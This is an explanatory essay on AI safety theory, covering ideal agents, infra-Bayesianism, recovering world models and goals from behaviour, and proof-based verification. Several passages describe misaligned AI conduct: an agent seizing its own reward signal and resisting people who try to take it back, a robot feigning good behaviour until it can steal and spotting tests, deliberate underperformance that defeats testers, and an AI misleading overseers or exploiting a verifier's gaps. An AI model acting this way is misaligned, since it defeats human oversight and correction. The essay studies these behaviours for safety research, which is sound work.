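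Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limitations. Their agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it won't be the first to cause a simple beneficial event that its mentors can't bring about. The mentors also have to stay safe in situations the agent created. And the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop that successor.

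### Interfering with the reward

Some results about ideal agents are warnings. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent may try to take control of its own reward.

Suppose a manager inspects a warehouse every evening and sends a robot a reward of 1 if it is tidy and 0 if it isn't. The robot may be rewarded for a tidy warehouse or for the arrival of a signal that reads 1, and every evening so far fits both explanations. One night the robot leaves the warehouse untidy and sends itself the signal, and the reward arrives. The first explanation predicted 0, so the robot drops it. No observation could have counted against the second, because the robot only learns about rewards that reach it. Its best plan is now to control the signal and stop anyone from taking it back.

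The conclusion requires several assumptions. The agent has to be able to think of the second explanation, and it can't start with a strong bias against it. It has to understand the value of testing its ideas, and the test can't require it to give up much. It needs a way to gain lasting control of the signal, which is unlikely if it can only make moves in a board game but more plausible if it can use the internet. It also has to be able to outmanoeuvre the people who would try to stop it.

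The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that such an agent would compete with people for resources such as energy and leave too little for growing food.

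Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies, including making the agent care only about the near future, training it to imitate people, and making it averse to risk. They have concerns about each. The pessimistic agent is an example of a risk-averse agent. If it took over its own reward for the first time, that would be an unprecedented event, so the 2020 theorem should cover it if the theorem's assumptions hold.

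Designers could also give the agent a goal other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, extends AIXI to pursue a much wider range of goals, partly because the original would arguably seek power whatever rewards people gave it. Researchers can use this extension to study other goals, but someone would still have to choose a safe one.

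### Is AIXI solving the wrong problem?

A commenter on the announcement of AIXI Labs, the safety organisation that Wyeth founded, argued that AIXI solves a different problem from the one AI developers face. Developers use reward to signal what they want, whereas AIXI maximises the reward itself, and its definition doesn't require it to work out what the sender meant. The commenter therefore wasn't surprised that agents like AIXI end up interfering with the signal.

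The commenter thought a better model would be an assistance game, in which an agent tries to help a person and has to learn what that person wants. Cohen and colleagues also considered this case, but the commenter thought they had combined an extremely capable learner with a very crude way for people to communicate with it. People know that everything they observe comes through their senses, and they still learn what others want.

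According to the commenter, today's developers have solved the signalling problem fairly well. They train models on human text, then reward them for short tasks that are easy to judge, through a channel that is relatively hard to tamper with. Developers will be slow to abandon this method because it works, and any replacement will also have to let them communicate what they want.

This objection is stronger for language models than for the brain-like systems that Byrnes expects, which would not start from human text. Developers would reject a design that obviously ignored their wishes, but they might not notice the problem in a system that followed its rewards faithfully until it could control those rewards. The commenter said it would be interesting to see a formal example, with a series of agents that get better at helping people until one stops responding to the signal.

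### When none of the hypotheses is true

The guarantees for both cautious agents require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, but the coin is actually fair. The agent will be more than 99 per cent sure that the figure is 60 when heads is 12 ahead, and equally sure that it is 40 when tails is 12 ahead. If the tosses continue for long enough, it will keep switching between the two, nearly certain each time of a false hypothesis. A pessimistic agent that considered only these two hypotheses would have the same problem.

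AIXI seems to avoid this by including every computable environment, but no real system can do the same. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, someone can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs a bit to which the predictor assigns no higher probability than the other. The predictor never learns this pattern, even though it is simple and computable. A person or another AI able to simulate an agent could create such an environment on purpose. AIXI avoids the problem only because it is not computable, and any computable approximation loses the guarantee.

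The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy takes a different approach, which she calls infra-Bayesianism. Each hypothesis can be a set of possibilities, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result within the set. For the coin, one hypothesis might be that the chance of heads is between 40 and 60 per cent and may change from toss to toss. A fair coin fits this hypothesis. If a £1 bet pays £3 for heads, the agent expects to gain at least 20 pence and accepts. If the bet pays £2, the worst expected result is a loss of 20 pence, so the agent declines.

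This lets an agent know one part of the world without a theory of the rest. It can believe, for example, that a lock opens only with the right key while assuming nothing about how the people around it behave. The aim is to guarantee that, if the real environment fits one of the agent's sets, the agent eventually does about as well as the worst case in that set allows. An agent that judges plans by their worst case might abandon a good plan halfway through, so its updates also have to keep track of what it would have earned if events had gone differently.

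Cohen and Hutter's agent also prepares for the worst case, but each of its world models completely describes the environment, and one of them has to be exactly right. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a set of possibilities that contains the truth. If the set is very broad, though, the worst case may be so bad that the guarantee is useless. Using sets doesn't remove traps either. An earlier result by Kosoy covers some environments with traps, but it requires an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one.

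### Agents inside their environment

AIXI treats its environment as separate from itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. A real AI runs on a computer that people can switch off, damage or reprogram, and safety researchers need a theory that allows for this. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

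The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. They tested it mathematically in about the simplest environment possible, which repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. If an adversary chooses the actions, joint AIXI's method of prediction can permanently fail to learn this pattern, which ordinary AIXI's method learns easily. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could also express the pattern by requiring each reply to match the last action while placing no constraint on the actions.

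The failure comes partly from the weights, because some programs stop producing output and the probabilities of the possible next symbols then add up to less than one. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale them to add up to one, the method learns every environment that involves no chance, whatever actions the adversary chooses. They don't know whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance. They also point out that joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never choose the ones that cause the failure.

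*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a different theory for agents that learn alongside one another, notes that Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI to illustrate the problem and didn't propose it as a good solution. Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It uses a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which lets an agent reason about environments containing agents as powerful as itself. This could be useful for studying a patchwork of AI systems. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. A real system might have a reason to acquire a faster processor, but an agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't.

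### The programme of AIXI Labs

Researchers are now trying to connect this theory to real systems. AIXI Labs, a small non-profit in London, announced its programme in July 2026. According to its job advertisement, its core team is Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. The group wants to make a stronger scientific case that superintelligence could threaten human survival. It also wants to build safeguards based on ideal agents and test those safeguards on language models. It takes much of its inspiration from Michael Cohen's work on cautious agents.

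The programme rests on the belief that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. The group admits that this claim "needs to be made more rigorous", and it isn't sure how such agents come to resemble AIXI or how closely they do. Its open questions include how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve, and how limits on computing power and model size affect the preference for simple explanations.

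Wyeth provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the main problems of alignment. On this view, a safety proposal should work for AIXI before people trust it with a system whose design they don't know. Researchers could use the theory this way even if no real system ever closely resembled AIXI, but they would then need another reason to believe that a proposal that worked for AIXI would also work in practice.

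The group thinks it could plausibly produce safeguards that companies actually use, but only if AI takes slightly longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. It isn't sure that either condition holds. Wyeth now suspects there is little time left and has moved away from purely theoretical research. The theory is therefore most likely to help if human-level AI arrives late. Researchers are also most likely to need it then, because the design is more likely to be unfamiliar.

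Another commenter worried that research on AIXI could help people build a dangerous agent. A member of the group replied that the group studies variants of AIXI to make language models safer, and would argue against training those models to be more like AIXI. The group accepts that the concern has some basis, because some people who had thought a lot about AIXI may have played important roles at companies that build large models.

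### Will real systems resemble the ideal?

The best evidence of a resemblance concerns prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof about wide neural networks whose settings are picked at random until they fit the data. Such a network is more likely than one might expect to compute something that a much narrower network could compute. In another study, a network trained on the output of random programs learned to approximate the ideal method of prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues caution that nobody has shown whether the bias toward narrow networks extends to all short programs, or what it means for the training methods that developers use.

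An agent also has to plan, and the case is weaker there. The commenter who favoured assistance games accepted that researchers could define a series of agents that approach AIXI, but saw little reason to expect ordinary training to produce one. *From AGI to ASI* notes that computable approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. Developers will therefore have to rely on shortcuts, and two systems with different shortcuts may fail in different ways even if they earn equally high rewards.

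A brain-like system that learned entirely from reward would probably resemble AIXI more than today's language models do. AIXI Labs claims that today's AIs already look more like AIXI than like the methods in reinforcement learning textbooks. The theory is harder to apply to Drexler's bounded services. A translation system that finishes a task and stops has no long-term reward to maximise, so developers may learn very little about it from results about agents that plan far ahead.

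A safety guarantee might not carry over even to a system that closely resembles the ideal agent. The pessimistic agent is safe because it always keeps some very unlikely models in which an unprecedented action leads to disaster. In the example with the 20-bit difference, such a model had less than a millionth of the total weight. A practical system would save computing power by dropping its least likely models first. It could then earn almost the same reward as the ideal agent on ordinary tasks but have none of its protection against catastrophe.

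Warnings carry over somewhat better, because they can show which assumption a safety plan depends on. If a plan fails for an ideal agent that can take control of its reward, it works for a weaker system only as long as that system can't or won't do the same. Developers can look for early signs of this in whatever system they build, but they can't tell from the argument how capable the system must become before it is dangerous.

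Theory can't settle how much useful work the cautious agents would have to give up. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to find out whether developers can make an agent cautious enough for real tasks without making it useless. They suggest adapting existing neural networks, and note that other researchers have already trained a form of pessimism into such networks. A successful experiment would show that one kind of network can be both useful and cautious, but researchers would have to repeat it for a system that learned in another way.

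## Can an unfamiliar system be checked from the outside?

A theory of ideal agents helps only if real systems come to resemble the ideal. Some researchers have looked for checks that work even if a system doesn't resemble the ideal and no one knows how it works inside. An inspector could infer the system's knowledge or goals from its choices, or could check each of its outputs before anyone uses it.

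### Recovering a world model from choices

Byrnes's brain-like system would have a world model because its designers built one in, but developers train many other AI systems without doing so. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, and that an outsider can recover it from the agent's choices. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what it is made of, so it could apply to a system developed by an unexpected route.

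The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and actions, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, possibly with alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine by carrying out a series of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

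The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a jammed door opens when a robot pushes it. The true figure is 70 per cent. She has the robot press a red or blue button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, blue has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a robot that knows how often the door opens will press blue. When *k* is 7, red has a 62 per cent chance, so it will press red. The tester tries every value of *k*, looking only at which button the robot presses first.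 She sees it switch from blue to red at 7 and concludes that the door opens about seven times in ten.

A less than perfect robot might switch too early or too late, which limits how much the tester can learn. If the true probability is p and her estimate is p̂, then:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of depth 101 reveals the door's behaviour to within about 7 percentage points. At depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.7 points. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model.

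The bound is much less useful for rare accidents. Suppose one push in 1,000 starts a fire. At depth 101, the error could be nearly five times as large as the probability, so the tester couldn't tell this door from one that never starts fires. To bring the error below the probability, she would need an agent competent at goals with more than 2,200 steps. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may not have learned about such rare events at all. Their setting also assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was, which excludes traps.

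A simplified version of the procedure was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

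*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but an agent that makes them must still learn one. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

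The procedure doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly without any world model, so a tester can't infer the environment's probabilities from its choices. An agent that deliberately chose badly would also defeat the procedure, which assumes competence. A tester who didn't already know the door might then recover a false model without noticing.

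### Goals that behaviour cannot separate

In the example of the door, the tester sets the goal and learns what the robot knows. If the robot has goals of its own, she has to infer them from what it does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that she can't do this without assuming something about how the robot plans. The paper is mainly about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to any agent that might not be fully rational.

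They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents its goal, and a planner, which turns that goal into actions. Suppose a robot at a pharmacy counter hands over medicine for valid prescriptions and refuses forged ones. Here are two goals it might have:

| Prescription | Action | Reward under the intended goal | Reward under the opposite goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Hand over medicine | 1 | −1 |
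| Valid | Refuse | −1 | 1 |
| Forged | Hand over medicine | −1 | 1 |
| Forged | Refuse | 1 | −1 |

A robot with the intended goal and a planner that picks the highest reward will fill the valid prescriptions and refuse the forged ones. A robot with the opposite goal and a planner that picks the lowest reward will do the same, and so will a robot that has no goal and follows a fixed list of instructions.

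The difference matters if the planner changes. Suppose engineers install one that always picks the highest reward. The robot with the intended goal carries on as before, but the one with the opposite goal starts refusing valid prescriptions and accepting forged ones. A system that kept learning might replace its own planner, and its earlier behaviour wouldn't show which of these two outcomes to expect.

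More testing doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve it either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the planner together. Adding two minus signs to that program makes it describe the opposite goal and the opposite planner, so the two pairs are almost equally simple.

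The fixed list of instructions is among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A preference for simplicity could therefore count against the right answer, though they argue this last point informally and do not prove it.

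People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A tester could make similar assumptions about an AI. If she assumed it planned competently, she could rule out the possibility that it always picks the lowest reward.

Competent planning is compatible with more than one goal. A robot might serve customers because it wants them to get their medicine, or because it wants to keep its job until it can steal the stock. If the robot were perfectly rational, an observer could in principle tell which goal it had by watching it in every possible environment. Real testers can try only a few environments, and the robot may recognise those as tests. Developers may also know which rewards they used in training, which is useful evidence even though the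 robot may have learned to want something else.

### When two minds must share a concept

The tester with the jammed door assumed that the robot thought in terms of doors, pushes and buttons, as people do. An unfamiliar system might make the same predictions as people while tracking different things. Someone who recovered its world model might then be unable to understand it, and a rule written in human terms might not correspond to anything in the system.

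Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind can be sure that another has the information needed to express its concepts. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes but doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. A latent is "natural" for several observations if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** Once you know the latent, each observation tells you nothing more about the others.
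- **Redundancy:** You can work out the latent from any one of the observations.

Temperature meets both conditions in a gas that has settled to an even temperature. A physicist can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated parts of the gas, because it is the same in both. Once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one part by measuring those in the other.

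Bob may never have heard of temperature, but whatever variable he uses must also account for everything the two parts have in common. That includes the temperature, since it can be read from either part, so Bob's variable must contain enough information to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds for any variable Bob might use, and that only natural latents are guaranteed to translate in this way. The second result holds because Bob could use a complete description of either part as his variable, so Alice's concept is guaranteed to translate only if each part alone is enough to determine it.

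The results still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately true. For example, a thousand flips of a biased coin will nearly always show which side it favours, and so will the next thousand. If the coin is almost fair, the two batches may give different results, so the side it seems to favour is only approximately redundant.

This could help people write rules that still make sense for a system with an unknown design. But the theorem requires both minds to make the same predictions about the observations and to divide them up in the same way. A system that knew much more than people would sometimes predict differently. Some observations also have no natural latent. Temperature fits the conditions unusually well, but it is much less clear that harm or consent does. For example, an observer can't tell from any small part of the scene whether someone consented to an operation.

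Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the system has the necessary information. Someone would still have to find that information among the system's internal variables. The system might also represent exactly what people mean by harm without having the goal of avoiding it.

Some evidence suggests that minds often share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and that researchers can find recognisable human concepts in neural networks. Different networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. However, many of the networks researchers have studied learned from human text or images, and a system that learned another way might share fewer of our concepts.

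### Programs that come with proofs

An inspector could avoid these difficulties by checking what a system produces. *Proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule. The supplier finds the proof and the recipient checks it, which is much easier and doesn't require trusting the supplier.

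Suppose a program copies a message into a block of memory with 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99, and must never write anywhere else. The program might keep a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one after each write, and stop when the counter reaches 100. Its proof uses these facts to show that every write lands in slots 0 to 99. The recipient's checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the code. If someone changes the stopping point to 101, the proof no longer matches the program, and the checker rejects the program.

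In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying proof checking to powerful AI. An AI can't prove something false, however intelligent it is, so people could demand proofs even from a system they don't understand or trust. The checker also avoids the obstacle in Rice's theorem, because it can reject any program without a valid proof.

They would extend the same rule to machines. Secure hardware would check for a proof before acting, so a DNA synthesiser would not fill an order without a proof of safety, and an AI chip would not run uncertified code. They call these arrangements "provable contracts".

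They divide creating proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering a method that works, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI already outperforms people at discovering methods in many areas, such as translation, but the resulting method is hidden in a neural network. They propose that other AI systems turn the method into ordinary code and write the proof, while people keep control of the specification. They expect most powerful systems in use to be proven programs of this kind, because the insides of neural networks look too messy to verify.

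If an unfamiliar system could turn its methods into code that people can verify, it wouldn't matter what kind of system discovered them. But some abilities may be impossible to turn into such code. Nobody has a precise specification of a good translation, for example, so it isn't clear what a proof about a translation program should show.

### Following one action through the check

Some safety rules concern an AI's effects on the world, not just what its program does inside a computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking these effects with three components: a world model that predicts what the AI's actions will do, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that looks for a proof that, if the world model is right, an action meets the specification.

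The paper argues that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the collapse rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a better theory.

One of the paper's examples is an AI that designs DNA sequences for use in medicine. With made-up figures, the check could work like this:

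1. The AI proposes a sequence. It has no direct access to the machine that makes DNA, so its proposal goes to the verifier.
2. The world model relates the structure of molecules to disease. Scientists are unsure about some of these relationships, so it gives a range. The chance that the product is dangerous is between one in ten million and one in two million.
3. The specification allows a chance of no more than one in a million.
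4. The verifier confirms that even the highest estimate is within the limit, and issues a certificate.
5. The machine checks the certificate and makes the DNA.

If the highest estimate had been one in 500,000, the machine would have refused. It would also have refused if the verifier had found no reliable upper limit, even if the sequence was harmless.

These steps don't depend on how the AI works. People have to understand the world model instead, which may be easier. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays well.

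One scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels provide strong guarantees. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. At level 8, the verifier can measure how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, and at level 10 people can also read and check the proof.

### Can anyone write the specification?

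Even a rule as narrow as the DNA one is hard to write, because whether a substance is harmful can depend on what people do with it. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because the same advice may help one person and hurt another, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers could use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but an AI that tried hard to reduce complaints might do so without reducing harm.

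Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the system should be optimised for. They suggest starting with tasks where the rule is clear, such as making a computer that nobody can log into without a password. Designers can also write a rule for a whole machine when they can't write one for its parts. For example, they can require a car to avoid collisions without defining what it means for its cameras to recognise a pedestrian. AI could help by proposing rules and finding cases where two versions of a rule give different results.

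These replies are strongest for narrow tasks. Many other methods also need a standard of good behaviour, but people who review a chatbot's answers can recognise many harmful ones without a formal definition, while a verifier needs one. Some harms, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, also don't come from any single action.

### When the world model is wrong

The certificate in the DNA example is only as reliable as the science behind it. If the product causes a disease by a process that nobody has discovered, the proof will be valid and the product will still be dangerous.

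Dalrymple and colleagues reply that designers can include this uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose someone proves that a plan is safe according to the world model, and the model has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. The plan then has at least a 90 per cent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps, but that minimum falls to 37 per cent over 10,000 steps. They therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited time and then checking it again. Monitors could also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two disagree.

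Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could include a set of things people might do, and that the verifier could require a plan to be safe for all of them. If the set includes everything a person could do, the verifier will reject almost any useful advice, because someone could misuse it. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents deal with uncertainty in a similar way, and the same difficulty arises.

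They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to build an accurate model of the world. But the AI might have that model when people don't. The procedure from Richens and colleagues could help by letting people extract the AI's knowledge and use it to check the AI's plans. However, the procedure would be least accurate about rare events, and an AI trying to mislead its overseers could give false answers.

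An AI can also find errors in the world model by searching for plans that pass verification. Suppose the model seriously underestimates the danger of one DNA sequence in a million. A sequence picked at random will almost certainly not be one of these. But an AI that searches millions of designs for unusually powerful ones that the verifier will accept may well find one, even if it doesn't intend any harm.

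Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Missing facts are probably a bigger problem than new physics. For example, nobody can deduce whether a molecule is toxic from the laws of physics alone, because toxicity also depends on the details of human cells.

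Hardware is a more immediate problem. Attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware too, and building it to reveal any tampering.

Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards that would stop powerful chips from running unproven code. These standards would protect people only from AI that runs on chips with this restriction. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system might need only one gaming graphics card, people could run it on existing cards, which don't have the restriction. Secure DNA synthesisers and locked laboratories would still make it harder for such a system to do some kinds of damage.

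The 2023 paper claims that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of human-level AI. Dalrymple and colleagues more cautiously say that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only way to get strong guarantees, and they recommend developing it alongside testing and other methods.

### Progress by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. It also funded Cifuentes's extension of the world-model theorem, so it has supported work on both reading a system's choices and checking its actions.

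AI has made the most visible progress in writing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system automatically proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the MetaMath collection in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. People had already proved those theorems, but by 2026 language models were producing new mathematical results. This makes it more plausible that AI could take over much of the work that made seL4 so expensive to verify.

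A computer can check a formal proof without knowing anything about the AI that wrote it, so proof checking would help with an unfamiliar system too. But someone has to make sure that the AI has proved the right statement. Suppose a company asks for a proof that nobody can log in without a password, and the AI translates this into a formal rule that covers only the main login page. The proof may be correct, but an attacker could still get in by resetting someone's password.

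Verification is less developed for agents that use world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their environment while building a simplified, symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. It cites work on several components, including learned models whose error can be measured, but presents the complete agent as a vision for future research.

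In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a system safe. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory, or how it evaluates and carries out plans. If the system learns from the results, those errors may affect its later decisions. A company that installed an excellent world model would therefore still have to check the rest of the system.

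### Using these tools on a new design

Suppose a laboratory has discovered a powerful learning method and doesn't understand how the resulting system works. The tools would give it different kinds of evidence:

| Tool | What it could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a world model | How the system expects common events to unfold, if it is competent and doesn't try to mislead | Rare events, and what the system wants |
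| Inferring goals from behaviour | Which goals fit its actions, given an assumption about how it plans | Whether that assumption is true |
| Natural latents | Which human concepts the system has enough information to express | Where that information is, and whether the system cares about it |
| Proof-carrying code | That a program it wrote obeys a stated rule | Whether the rule is the right one |
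| World model, specification and verifier | That an action is acceptable if the world model is right | Harms that the model or the specification leaves out |

The laboratory could start using proof-carrying code straight away. It could keep the system isolated, ask it for programs and proofs, and release only those that passed a trusted checker. Users would then have a guarantee that each program obeyed the stated rule, whatever the system's goals were. That guarantee would still depend on protecting the checker and the isolation from attack, and its value would depend on whether the rule covered everything the users cared about.

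Such a system might be very valuable to software companies and mathematicians. But it couldn't run a business, treat patients or negotiate a contract, because nobody knows how to write a complete specification for those jobs. To use it for the full range of human work, the laboratory would have to allow actions that no proof covered and need some other reason to trust it.
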